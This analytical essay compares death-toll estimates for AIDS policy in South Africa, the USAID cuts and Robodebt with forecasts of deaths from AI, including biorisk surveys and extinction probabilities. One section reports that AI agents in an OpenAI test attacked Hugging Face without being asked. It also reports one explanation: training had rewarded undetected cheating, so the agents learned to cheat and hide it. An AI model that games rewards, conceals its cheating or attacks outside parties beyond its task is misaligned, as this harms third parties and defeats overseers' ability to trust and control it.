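Nattrass (2008), in *AIDS and the scientific governance of medicine in post-apartheid South Africa*, estimated that the government could have prevented 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections between 1999 and 2007. One province, the Western Cape, had defied national policy and was already treating people. Nattrass used a demographic model from the Actuarial Society of South Africa to estimate what would have happened if the whole country had treated people at the same pace. The Western Cape's record shows that this pace was possible under South African conditions, but it was the fastest province, and others might have struggled to keep up.

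Geffen compared the two studies in *Lost benefit of ARVs in South Africa*, an article in an HIV treatment bulletin. He reported that neither researcher had known of the other's work, and concluded that their agreement increases confidence in both. But they studied the same epidemic and made similar assumptions about what was feasible. Treatment coverage in the Western Cape rose from 10 per cent in 2000 to 65 per cent in 2007. If it rose steadily, it would have been about 49 per cent in 2005, close to the 50 per cent that Chigwedere and colleagues assumed.

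The near-identical totals are also partly luck, because Nattrass covered nine years and Chigwedere and colleagues six. Over the same six years, her estimate would have been lower than theirs, possibly because a demographic model can account for treated patients who die within the period. The agreement is good evidence that the delay caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, but weaker evidence for any more exact figure.

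### From a regression to 14 million deaths

For USAID, most of the deaths in the best-known estimate lie in the future. Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, the Lancet paper behind the figure of 14 million, started with the past. They collected death rates and USAID funding for 133 countries for each year from 2001 to 2021, and sorted the funding into four levels, from less than $2 per person a year to more than $7. They then fitted a regression, a statistical model that in simplified form is:

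*log(death rate) = country + level of USAID funding + other conditions + time*

The "country" term accounts for whatever stayed constant in a country, such as its geography. The estimate therefore depends on whether a country's death rate was lower in years when the country received more aid. The other conditions include income, education, clean water and hospital beds. At the highest level of funding, the death rate was 15 per cent lower than at the lowest level, and for children under five it was 32 per cent lower.

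To convert this into a number of deaths, the researchers set USAID funding to zero in the model and left everything else unchanged. Modeled deaths over the 21 years rose by about 92 million.

They projected deaths to 2030 under two scenarios. In the first, funding stayed at its 2023 level. In the second, USAID lost 83 per cent of its funding in 2025 and all of it from 2026 onwards. There were 1.8 million more deaths in the second scenario than in the first in 2025 and roughly 2.5 million more in each later year, for a total of 14 million, with an uncertainty interval from 8.5 to 19.7 million. The interval covers uncertainty within the model but not the possibility that the government would cut less than they assumed.

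### Did USAID really save 92 million lives?

The Economist published a critical review of these estimates in July 2026, which the Hindustan Times republished. The columnist first objects that the estimates may suffer from *confounding*, meaning that something else may explain why aid and falling mortality go together. The poorest countries received the most aid and also had the most room for improvement. Aid officials may also favour countries with well-run health services, which would have saved lives without the aid.

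The researchers controlled for much more than income, the only control the columnist mentions. But they recorded each condition only as above or below the median. A country that became much richer without crossing the median therefore counts as unchanged, and the estimated effect of aid could include the effect of that growth. The researchers report that the results held in other versions of the model, but admit that they cannot entirely rule out confounding.

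Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) makes a simpler argument for doubting that one agency saved 92 million lives. If the world's death rate had stayed at its level before 2001, only about 79 million more people would have died over the next two decades. The two numbers don't strictly contradict each other, because without aid the death rate might have risen, for example as AIDS spread. Still, both can be right only if nearly everything else that changed in those years, including economic growth and the work of other donors, did not reduce deaths on balance, which is hard to believe.

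Reason also claims, too strongly, that any rising quantity, such as the American stock market, would have produced the same result in the model. A share index is the same for every country in a given year, whereas the regression also draws on differences in how much aid countries received. The researchers also tested deaths from injuries, which aid should hardly affect, and found no significant association. But in one place they say their control for worldwide trends covers certain crisis years, and in another they say it covers every year. If they controlled only for the crisis years, they could have mistaken part of a worldwide fall in mortality for an effect of aid.

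The AIDS figures are another reason to be cautious about the 92 million. By the model's estimate, USAID prevented 25.5 million AIDS deaths up to 2021. But the paper cites an estimate that PEPFAR as a whole had saved about 25 million lives by 2024, and USAID carried out only 60 per cent of PEPFAR's direct work with countries in 2023. For malaria, however, the model's estimate is 8 million, fewer than the 11.7 million that others credit to the American malaria programme and its partners. The 92 million is probably too high, but these comparisons cannot show by how much.

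### Counting from the money that was cut

Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur (2025) of the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, multiplied the dollars cut by the lives saved per dollar of aid, rather than run a regression of this kind. They took the second figure from studies of particular programmes. For their first estimate, in June 2025, they used the administration's list of cancelled awards, which it had given to Congress. The list was incomplete, and officials reversed some of the cancellations. In December they used actual government spending instead.

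They estimated that the cut in USAID spending for the 2025 financial year caused about 510,000 deaths if measured against 2023 spending, and about 1 million if measured against 2024. The cut is slightly smaller against 2024, at $5.1 billion rather than $5.4 billion, but more of it fell on health because health spending had risen that year. They estimate that a dollar spent on health saves about five times as many lives as a dollar spent on humanitarian aid. Neither baseline is obviously right, since nobody knows what the government would have spent in 2025 if it had kept USAID.

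The Center's estimate covers one financial year and the Lancet's 14 million covers six years, so the two don't measure the same thing, though people often compare them as if they did. The Lancet projection for 2025 alone is 1.8 million, which is still about two to three and a half times the Center's estimate.

### The assumption that matters most

The Lancet projection is higher because it is based on a much larger cut, not because it has a higher estimate of deaths per dollar. USAID managed more than $35 billion in 2024, so a cut of 83 per cent would be about $29 billion, and 1.8 million deaths would be roughly 61,000 per billion dollars. The Center's estimates are equivalent to between 94,000 and 198,000 per billion. The Center counted only health and humanitarian aid, which save the most lives, while the Lancet paper covers all of USAID's work.

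The columnist in The Economist makes this his second objection. American aid has fallen by about a third, and the heaviest cuts were to areas such as education and promoting democracy. The global health budget for 2026 is $10 billion, only $2.4 billion less than the year before. The objection is in one respect stronger than he makes it, because in the Lancet paper's scenario USAID's funding disappears completely after 2025. He describes that scenario as a cut of 83 per cent, as a UCLA press release did.

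The Lancet figure for 2025 is based on a cut of 83 per cent. If we scale it down in proportion to a cut of a third, it becomes about 700,000, which is within the Center's range. This is crude, because the model isn't linear and the cuts did not fall evenly, but it suggests that the size of the assumed cut explains most of the disagreement about that year.

A later study of aid from all donors shows the same sensitivity. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026) projects 9.4 million deaths by 2030 if aid keeps falling at its current pace and 22.6 million if governments cut much more. The two projections' uncertainty intervals don't overlap. Either projection alone would badly mislead readers about how much is known, because the researchers cannot tell which path governments will choose.

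Forecasters had little time to work out how far foreign aid would fall. The magazine Asterisk commissioned forecasts of the death toll when aid seemed likely to fall to almost nothing, but the government then restored some of it. A forecast that was reasonable when it was made can therefore be a poor estimate of what happened. The Lancet researchers wrote that the deaths would follow unless the government reversed the cuts, so their projection was also a warning, and citing it in 2026 as a count of the dead misuses it.

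The columnist's third objection is that aid achieves less than it used to. Deaths among young children in developing countries fell from 79 per 1,000 births in 2000 to 42 in 2016, but only to 37 by 2022, because countries had already made most of the easy improvements. This is a good reason to doubt that *extra* aid would save as many lives as before, but a weaker reason to doubt that taking aid away causes deaths. The Center estimates that the cancelled awards had supported 2.3 million people on antiretroviral drugs, which patients still need after taking them for ten years.

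Even a simple calculation can go wrong if it is based on mistaken assumptions about the programme. Researchers at Boston University divided the $160 million budget of a nutrition programme by $150, the price of the food a starving child needs. This gave 1.1 million missing treatments, from which they estimated at least 168,000 deaths. According to a columnist, most of the money had gone on preventing malnutrition and little on this food, and the government had moved the programme to another department without cutting it.

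### Elon Musk's zero and the deaths people have seen

Reporters have found many deaths caused by the cuts, and any one of them is enough to disprove Musk's claim that nobody has died. "There is not even a single dead child!" he wrote in June 2026. The columnist describes Prudence, a 25-year-old in Malawi who died in labour in her village after an ambulance service lost its American funding. Health workers told him she was one of ten mothers who would have reached a clinic if there had been transport. Atul Gawande, who used to run global health at USAID, has gathered more than 1,200 such reports with a team of journalists, according to Common Dreams' *Journalists Set the Record Straight*.

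Musk replies that organisations that lose money will invent sad stories to get it back. He called the claims of deaths "absolute nonsense" in an interview reported in IBTimes UK's *'Zero Died Because of DOGE'*. Charities do have a motive to exaggerate, and each of these cases contains a small counterfactual judgement, for instance that a woman would have survived if she had reached the clinic. Some of those judgements are surely mistaken, but all of them would have to be mistaken for Musk to be right.

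The 1,200 reports are of little use for estimating the total, because reporters visit few villages. That requires data on whole populations, which are scarce. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, cholera deaths rose from 409 to 1,888 in a year, according to Truthout's *Global Health Workers Describe Impact a Year After Trump Admin Shut Down*. USAID had been paying for clean water in Goma, and when it stopped, families went back to drinking from a lake. But the region had also come under bombardment, so one can't attribute the whole increase to the cuts.

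The most useful evidence so far may be an American working paper cited by Nicholas Kristof, a New York Times columnist. As he describes it in The New Republic's *Elon Musk Spirals All Weekend Over His Deadly USAID Cuts*, the aid cuts increased deaths among people on antiretroviral drugs by 26 per cent in the first year. This result could tie deaths to the cuts much more closely than a regression over two decades. To estimate the number of deaths from it, one would also need to know how many of these patients normally die in a year and which countries the increase applies to.

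The cuts made the deaths harder to count. Brooke Nichols, who leads the Boston University team, told The Public's Radio that the programmes being cut had funded many of the health systems that might have collected the data. The effects of malnutrition and untreated disease also take years to appear, according to ABC News' *What to know about USAID* (2026). Kenny and Sandefur conclude that without figures from the field "any estimates of lives lost remain guesswork", including their own, but they have little doubt that many people have died. Their colleague Lee Crawfurd urged caution about precise numbers in comments to CNN, but also expects that large numbers of people will die.

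Journalists often miss the distinction between counted and modelled deaths. The New Republic reports that Boston University "counted" 780,000 deaths, though the figure comes from Nichols' model. DevelopmentAid's *One year on* cites ImpactCounter, an online tracker that Nichols created, for 53,577 additional child deaths from malaria. That number is the model's output under a particular set of assumptions, though its exactness makes it look like a count.

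### What to state with a death toll

Anyone who uses one of these numbers, whether as a yardstick for AI or for something else, also takes on the choices behind it.

| Estimate | Counterfactual | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chigwedere and colleagues: 334,300 | Treatment programme reaching 50% of patients | 2000–05 | Estimated past deaths and the gap in treatment |
| Nattrass: 343,000 | Treatment at the Western Cape's pace | 1999–2007 | Demographic model of the past |
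| Cavalcanti and colleagues: 14 million | Funding stays at its 2023 level | 2025–30 | Projection that assumes USAID's funding ends |
| Center for Global Development: 510,000 to 1 million | Spending stays at its 2023 or 2024 level | Financial year 2025 | Money cut, multiplied by past results |
| Gawande: more than 1,200 | Each person keeps the aid they relied on | Reported by June 2026 | Individual reports |

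Two estimates that agree on everything else can still differ because they cover different periods. If the Center's estimated death toll for 2025 were repeated every year until 2030, the total would be between 3 and 6 million, several times the one-year figure, even though the cuts would be no deadlier in any given year.

These estimates don't show how to divide responsibility for the deaths. Kenny and Sandefur's figures are "gross", meaning that they don't account for what other governments did in response. Nigeria's lawmakers, for example, added $200 million to the health budget after American health aid to the country fell by perhaps $500 million. If a government replaces all the lost aid, the cut causes no deaths there, though the government has less to spend on other things.

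Other rich countries mostly widened the gap. Cavalcanti and colleagues list cuts to aid budgets of 40 per cent in Britain and 37 per cent in France. The columnist in The Economist thinks rich governments followed America's example. If so, some of the deaths from the British and French cuts are also attributable to the American decision, unless those governments would have cut aid anyway. The Center's estimates leave these deaths out.

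Shares of responsibility also don't have to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose that a clinic closes because the United States stops paying for it and the local government doesn't take over. If either government had paid, the patients who died would have lived, so every death is attributable to each decision. Adding the two tolls together counts the same people twice. This doesn't mean the two governments are equally to blame, since one may have had far more money and warning than the other.

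## Estimating future deaths from AI deployment

Researchers who estimate the deaths caused by closing USAID can eventually check their results against mortality records, even if those records are incomplete. Forecasters cannot yet do this for deaths AI might cause in the 2030s, so they rely on the harm AI has already done, models of the steps that could lead to a disaster, and people's judgements of how likely human extinction is. Each of these is weaker evidence than the one before it but concerns a larger possible number of deaths.

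### Deaths and break-ins so far

The clearest recorded deaths from AI were in road accidents. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The deaths that people blame on chatbots are mostly suicides. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death. The parents' claims about what caused these deaths are allegations, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's.

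Saved conversations can show that a chatbot's answers were dangerous, but not whether the person would have lived without them. The total number of suicides caused by chatbots is even harder to estimate. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group that large, some people will kill themselves whatever a chatbot writes, and others may be alive because it persuaded them to call a helpline. The lawsuits therefore don't show whether chatbots have increased or reduced suicides overall.

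The AI incidents that caused most alarm in 2026 were break-ins. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported in *Sztuczna inteligencja może unicestwić ludzkość* (2026) that OpenAI then had to warn more than a hundred outside organisations about its agents' activity. Nobody is known to have died as a result.

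An essay in Breakthrough Journal (2026) gives a mundane explanation of the attack. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents had learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks in a poorly secured test environment, with the safeguards of its commercial products switched off. The essay adds that every high-profile incident has involved models in tests designed to find their limits, and compares these tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft until something fails. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is too kind to OpenAI, because test flights don't normally harm outsiders and this attack hit Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

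The break-ins show that AI agents can get past barriers and attack outsiders without anyone asking them to, but they are little help in estimating how many people such agents could kill. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains why analysts can't simply extend the record into the future. They can draw a trend line for terrorism because there have been many attacks of different sizes, but AI has caused far fewer deaths. A line drawn through those few deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe present systems, and people are worried about later ones.

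### Robodebt and deaths through policy

AI could also cause deaths without escaping human control, if governments use it to make decisions about people's lives. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from the mid-2010s until 2019, is a precedent. The government wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings. Its system divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

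This method fails for anyone with irregular work. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. The system then calculated a debt, and the person had to prove they did not owe it. The government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people.

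A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. People also cite a much larger number, 2,030, which is how many people died between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving a letter under the scheme, according to government figures. Those figures did not give causes of death, and most of these people would probably have died in that period anyway, so 2,030 is not a count of deaths attributable to the scheme.

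Robodebt shows how far a single mistake can spread once officials stop checking individual cases, though it used simple arithmetic and so isn't evidence of what advanced AI can do. It also suggests a way to estimate deaths from an automated decision in advance, by counting the people subject to it and estimating how much a wrong decision would raise their risk of dying. The toll can't exceed the number of people affected, which makes this kind of harm easier to bound than an epidemic.

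### Multiplying the steps

For a disaster that has never happened, analysts can break the path to it into steps and multiply their probabilities:

*P(disaster) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 if step 1 happens) × P(step 3 if steps 1 and 2 happen) × …*

An analyst can estimate the chance of an AI disaster by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. Five steps with a 50 per cent chance each give about 3 per cent. Critics can then dispute one step without rejecting the whole estimate. But the estimate will be too low if the analyst overlooks other paths to the same disaster, or forgets that success at one step often makes the next more likely. For instance, an AI system able to deceive its makers is probably also good at persuading other people.

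Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this type, one for each of nine kinds of cyberattack. In simplified form, each model is:

*expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack*

They first estimated these four factors for a world with little or no AI, using data on past attacks. Then they estimated how each factor would change as AI scored higher on two standard tests of hacking skill. For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To cover all the scenarios, they also used language models to simulate experts, and asked a human expert to look for implausible answers. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied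 them, which gave a range for the total damage.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. The increase was significantly larger for a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in the two tests, and systems have since improved enough that this case may now be more relevant. No single factor explained most of the increase. Because the four factors multiply, the damage would rise about fivefold if AI raised each of them by half.

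Errors also multiply, so if each factor could be twice or half its estimated value, the total could be sixteen times too high or too low. The human experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and the simulated experts often expected much smaller increases in those quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The finding that AI raises the risk in most scenarios is more trustworthy than any estimate of how much. Murray and colleagues also measured damage in money, so estimating deaths from their models would require another uncertain factor, such as how many patients die when an attack shuts down a hospital.

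In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a prize contest entry, Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. But Bates warned that averages mislead when the probabilities of the steps leading to catastrophe are uncertain by orders of magnitude, and preferred to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. For example, if a risk is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, the average is about 5 per cent, which describes neither case well. A government that doesn't know which case it faces still has to plan for both, so it can't just use the lower figure.

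### How AI might change the risk of an epidemic

The most useful forecasts of mass deaths from AI concern biology. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology how likely humans are to cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. It asked the same question of 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world affairs. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 78 per cent of them had a doctorate. The results appeared in 2025 in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

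The median expert put the probability at 0.3 per cent for the year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. If these yearly risks stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 per cent at the lower rate and 14 per cent at the higher one. AI accounts for only the difference between the two rates, 1.2 percentage points a year.

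Most participants expected AI to reach this level on the test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, according to tests by the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The experts gave their estimate of a 1.5 per cent yearly risk in answer to a hypothetical question, so o3's result does not establish that the risk is already that high. Some of them may have assumed that an AI with such a score would also be much more useful to someone working in a laboratory, which does not follow from the score alone.

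Active Site later tested that step in a randomised trial of how access to language models affects people's laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, compared the results with predictions and found that superforecasters had been more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for an outbreak in 2028, which suggests that the models had helped less than they feared. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

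The forecasters also said that if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely. They evidently think skill is only one of several obstacles and that the others would remain.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how safeguards would affect the risk of an epidemic. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent. With two kinds of safeguard, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase. The first requires companies to keep their most advanced models private and stop users from getting round the built-in restrictions. The second requires major economies to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The 0.4 per cent estimate therefore doesn't apply if companies publish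 capable models for anyone to download.

These forecasts are still judgements, but they concern a definite event in a particular year, and researchers can test some of their assumptions. The event has no upper limit on deaths. An epidemic that kills 110,000 people and one that kills 100 million both count as a "yes", so the probability alone does not give a death toll.

### How likely is extinction?

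Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone are mostly direct judgements made without a formal model. The best-known organised attempt is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast* reports that about 80 experts on threats to humanity, including 32 AI specialists, and 88 superforecasters first gave their own estimates. They then worked in teams, some of which had both experts and superforecasters, commented on one another's forecasts, and revised them after reading another team's arguments. The best comments won $1,000 prizes.

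In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 per cent and 2.13 per cent, according to Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?*. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so estimates of future deaths should consider these higher probabilities as well as the risk of extinction.

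The tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and participants might answer differently now. Some people who have worked at AI companies give much higher estimates:

| Who | Chance that AI kills everyone | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind | 50% | Expects the next two to ten years to be decisive |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within ten years |
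| AI experts in the 2022 tournament (median) | 3% | By 2100 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament (median) | 0.38% | By 2100 |

The disagreement is larger than it looks because the estimates cover periods of different lengths. If we spread each risk evenly over its period, Hubinger's 10 per cent is about 1 per cent a year and the 3 per cent from the tournament's AI experts is about 0.04 per cent a year, so Hubinger's yearly figure is more than 25 times as high. But the table doesn't show that experts have changed their minds since 2022, because Irving and Hubinger are two people who chose to speak publicly, while the tournament figures are medians of whole groups.

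Journalists can also give an estimate more authority when they repeat it. Rzeczpospolita, which reports Irving's estimate, describes Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent as Anthropic's official position, although he gave it as his personal view.

### Could AI kill everyone if it tried?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, distrusted such probabilities. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), he describes working with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

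RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. It found that a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, because there are too few warheads to kill such a widely dispersed population. Disease was a plausible threat, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, though industrial gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could.

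Vermeer concludes that causing human extinction would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while concealing its plan, and keep running after society collapsed. He nevertheless thinks that someone could create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

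Breakthrough Journal finds the RAND study's reasoning inconsistent, because an AI that could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet could presumably build more warheads too. Its more important criticism is that the study rules out extinction by nuclear war while accepting that such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. Whether a plague kills 99.99 per cent of people or all of them makes almost no difference to a count of deaths among people now alive, though it matters greatly to those who also care about future generations. The study is therefore hardly reassuring about how many people could die, even though it is reassuring about the survival of the species.

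### What the Lancet commission estimated

In October 2026 the Lancet published an assessment of 17 threats to health up to 2100 by a commission of 35 people from various fields. The commission found that two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, could cause extinction. According to Rzeczpospolita, it considered three ways AI might do this: AI could help people design and mass-produce biological weapons, autonomous weapons could fail catastrophically, or humans could permanently lose control of a superintelligence. Losing control of a superintelligence goes well beyond what most people would call misuse.

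The commission estimated that malicious AI could cause the loss of about 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100. If everyone alive today died, the loss would be roughly 300 billion years, assuming an average of 30 to 40 healthy years left per person. The commission's figure is far smaller, so it must either reflect a low probability or describe disasters that most people survive, and Common Dreams does report that the likelihood is low. Rzeczpospolita puts immediate deaths from a nuclear war at about 133 million, a figure that counts deaths rather than years of healthy life and leaves out people who would die later.

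News reports make the AI figure look more comparable with the figures for other threats than it is. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* describes it as about the same as the figures for natural pandemics and obesity, but Rzeczpospolita puts obesity at 23.1 billion years, more than twice the AI figure. Whichever is right, the evidence for AI and obesity is very different. Researchers have measured rising obesity in every country, whereas the commission notes that there has been no malicious AI event "of a truly global magnitude". The forecasters it consulted also disagreed widely about AI. An editorial in the journal said the aim was to prompt action, not to rank the threats.

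### Are extinction probabilities good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for this risk.

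One way to estimate the probability of extinction by AI is to use past frequencies, as car insurers do, but nothing like it has happened before. Another is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress. The remaining option is personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave estimates of 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to read off the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between those two groups at a factor of at least 100, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

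Forecasters' records on other questions may be a poor guide to their accuracy on very unlikely events. In one thought experiment, two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million danger. The first is plainly better, but their scores would take a huge number of forecasts to show this with confidence, because the two differ only on rare events and the difference in score is tiny even there. If the second forecaster's minimum is *e*, the average gap between their scores is about *e*², while random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. The number needed is therefore roughly 1/*e*⁴, which is 100 million when *e* is 1 per cent. Under another common scoring rule, it is about a trillion.

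This is a strong argument against trusting a superforecaster's 0.38 per cent merely because the person is good at predicting elections, but it doesn't show that the true risk is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates are probably too high, since people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and some scoring rules punish anyone who wrongly calls an event impossible. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might guess too low, but set these aside on the grounds that those who want to restrict other people's freedom should carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

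Two writers in Breakthrough Journal reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They have spent their careers disputing predictions of environmental collapse, and say they have no special knowledge of AI. They think that apparently precise probabilities of doom distract from dangers such as biological weapons, where the new risks resemble old ones and remedies are more readily available. They want analysts to examine how each catastrophe could happen, which is the aim of the models of cyberattacks and epidemics. Those models also contain many guesses, but critics can identify them.

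*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends forecasting. It argues that probabilities make people accountable because others can check who predicts AI progress accurately. For example, the biology study showed within months that most participants had underestimated how soon AI would match the virologists. But this helps much less with forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive afterwards to check them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of AI's progress and its economic effects.

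A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why governments should not also want policies that would work if the risk were high.

The strongest reply to the objection that the probability of extinction is unknown is that a government still has to act as if it had an estimate. Suppose it rejects a $10 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If it normally spends up to $10 million to save a life, the same money would save 1,000 people elsewhere. With a world population of 8 billion, the programme would save more lives on average if the chance of extinction were above about one in 800,000. Rejecting it therefore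 implies that the government thinks the chance is lower, doubts that the programme would work, or has some other reason for saying no.

The reply shows only that the programme is worth funding if the risk exceeds one in 800,000. Every estimate in the table is far above that, so on these assumptions the government should pay for the programme whether it believes the superforecasters or Irving. This would be a mistake only if all the estimates were too high by a factor of thousands, which Narayanan and Kapoor would not rule out. Halting AI development would cost vastly more, so whether the risk is 0.38 or 50 per cent could change that decision. Their objection is therefore strongest against the drastic policies they had in mind, and much weaker against cheap precautions such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

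Another of their readers noticed that AI risk has no baseline, a problem that better forecasting alone can't solve. An astronomer can state the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. There is no equivalent figure for AI, because people build it, and companies work on controlling it as part of making a product that customers will buy. When Hubinger says "more than 10 per cent", he must be assuming something about how hard companies and governments will try to prevent the disaster. Unless he states that assumption, a government can't use his figure to work out how many lives a particular decision would save.

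## Putting past and possible deaths on one scale

Expected deaths per year is a unit that fits both a past policy decision and a possible AI catastrophe:

*expected deaths per year = chance of the event in a year × average deaths if it happens*

Dividing a forecaster's ten-year probability by ten gives a rough yearly figure. Harm that has already happened has a probability of 1, so the estimate of attributable deaths stays the same.

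### One table, worked through

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* thought that AI with the skill of top virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the smallest number the survey counted, the added risk would be 0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 expected deaths a year. If each killed 15 million, about twice the recorded toll of Covid-19, the added risk would be 180,000 expected deaths a year.

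If 8.2 billion people are alive and the chance of extinction within ten years is 1 per cent, the expected death toll is 82 million, or 8.2 million a year. A chance of 0.01 per cent gives 82,000 a year.

| Harm | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra epidemics, each small | 1.2 points a year | 100,000 | 1,200 |
| Extinction, low estimate | 0.01% in ten years | 8.2 billion | 82,000 |
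| Extra epidemics, each large | 1.2 points a year | 15 million | 180,000 |
| Closure of USAID | Already happened | 500,000 to 1 million in 2025 | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Extinction, high estimate | 1% in ten years | 8.2 billion | 8.2 million |

The two extinction rows differ only in the assumed probability, and the aid closure falls between them. Extinction causes more expected deaths than the aid closure once its probability over ten years passes a threshold somewhere between 0.06 and 0.12 per cent. The extra epidemics would also cause more if they killed 42 to 83 million people on average.

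In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. Spread evenly over the years, that comes to about 400,000 expected deaths a year, slightly fewer than from the aid closure. The AI experts' estimate of 3 per cent comes to about 3 million a year. The claim that AI is deadlier than the end of USAID therefore depends on an assumed probability, even if none is stated.

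### Why the average epidemic is so hard to pin down

The table treats every epidemic as the same size, but real ones vary enormously. Their harm is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few very large events dominate the total. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), by Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI, compares several sources on the size of epidemics. Most of them imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 and 1.1 million, so much of the average comes from events that hardly ever happen.

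Road deaths are different. A country's toll next year will probably be close to this year's, so the average is a good guide to what will happen. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, conclude from 2,500 years of epidemics that nobody should compare their death tolls with those of car accidents or falls from ladders. They found that the largest epidemics follow a power law, which in its simplest form is:

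*share of epidemics that kill more than x people = (u / x)^α*

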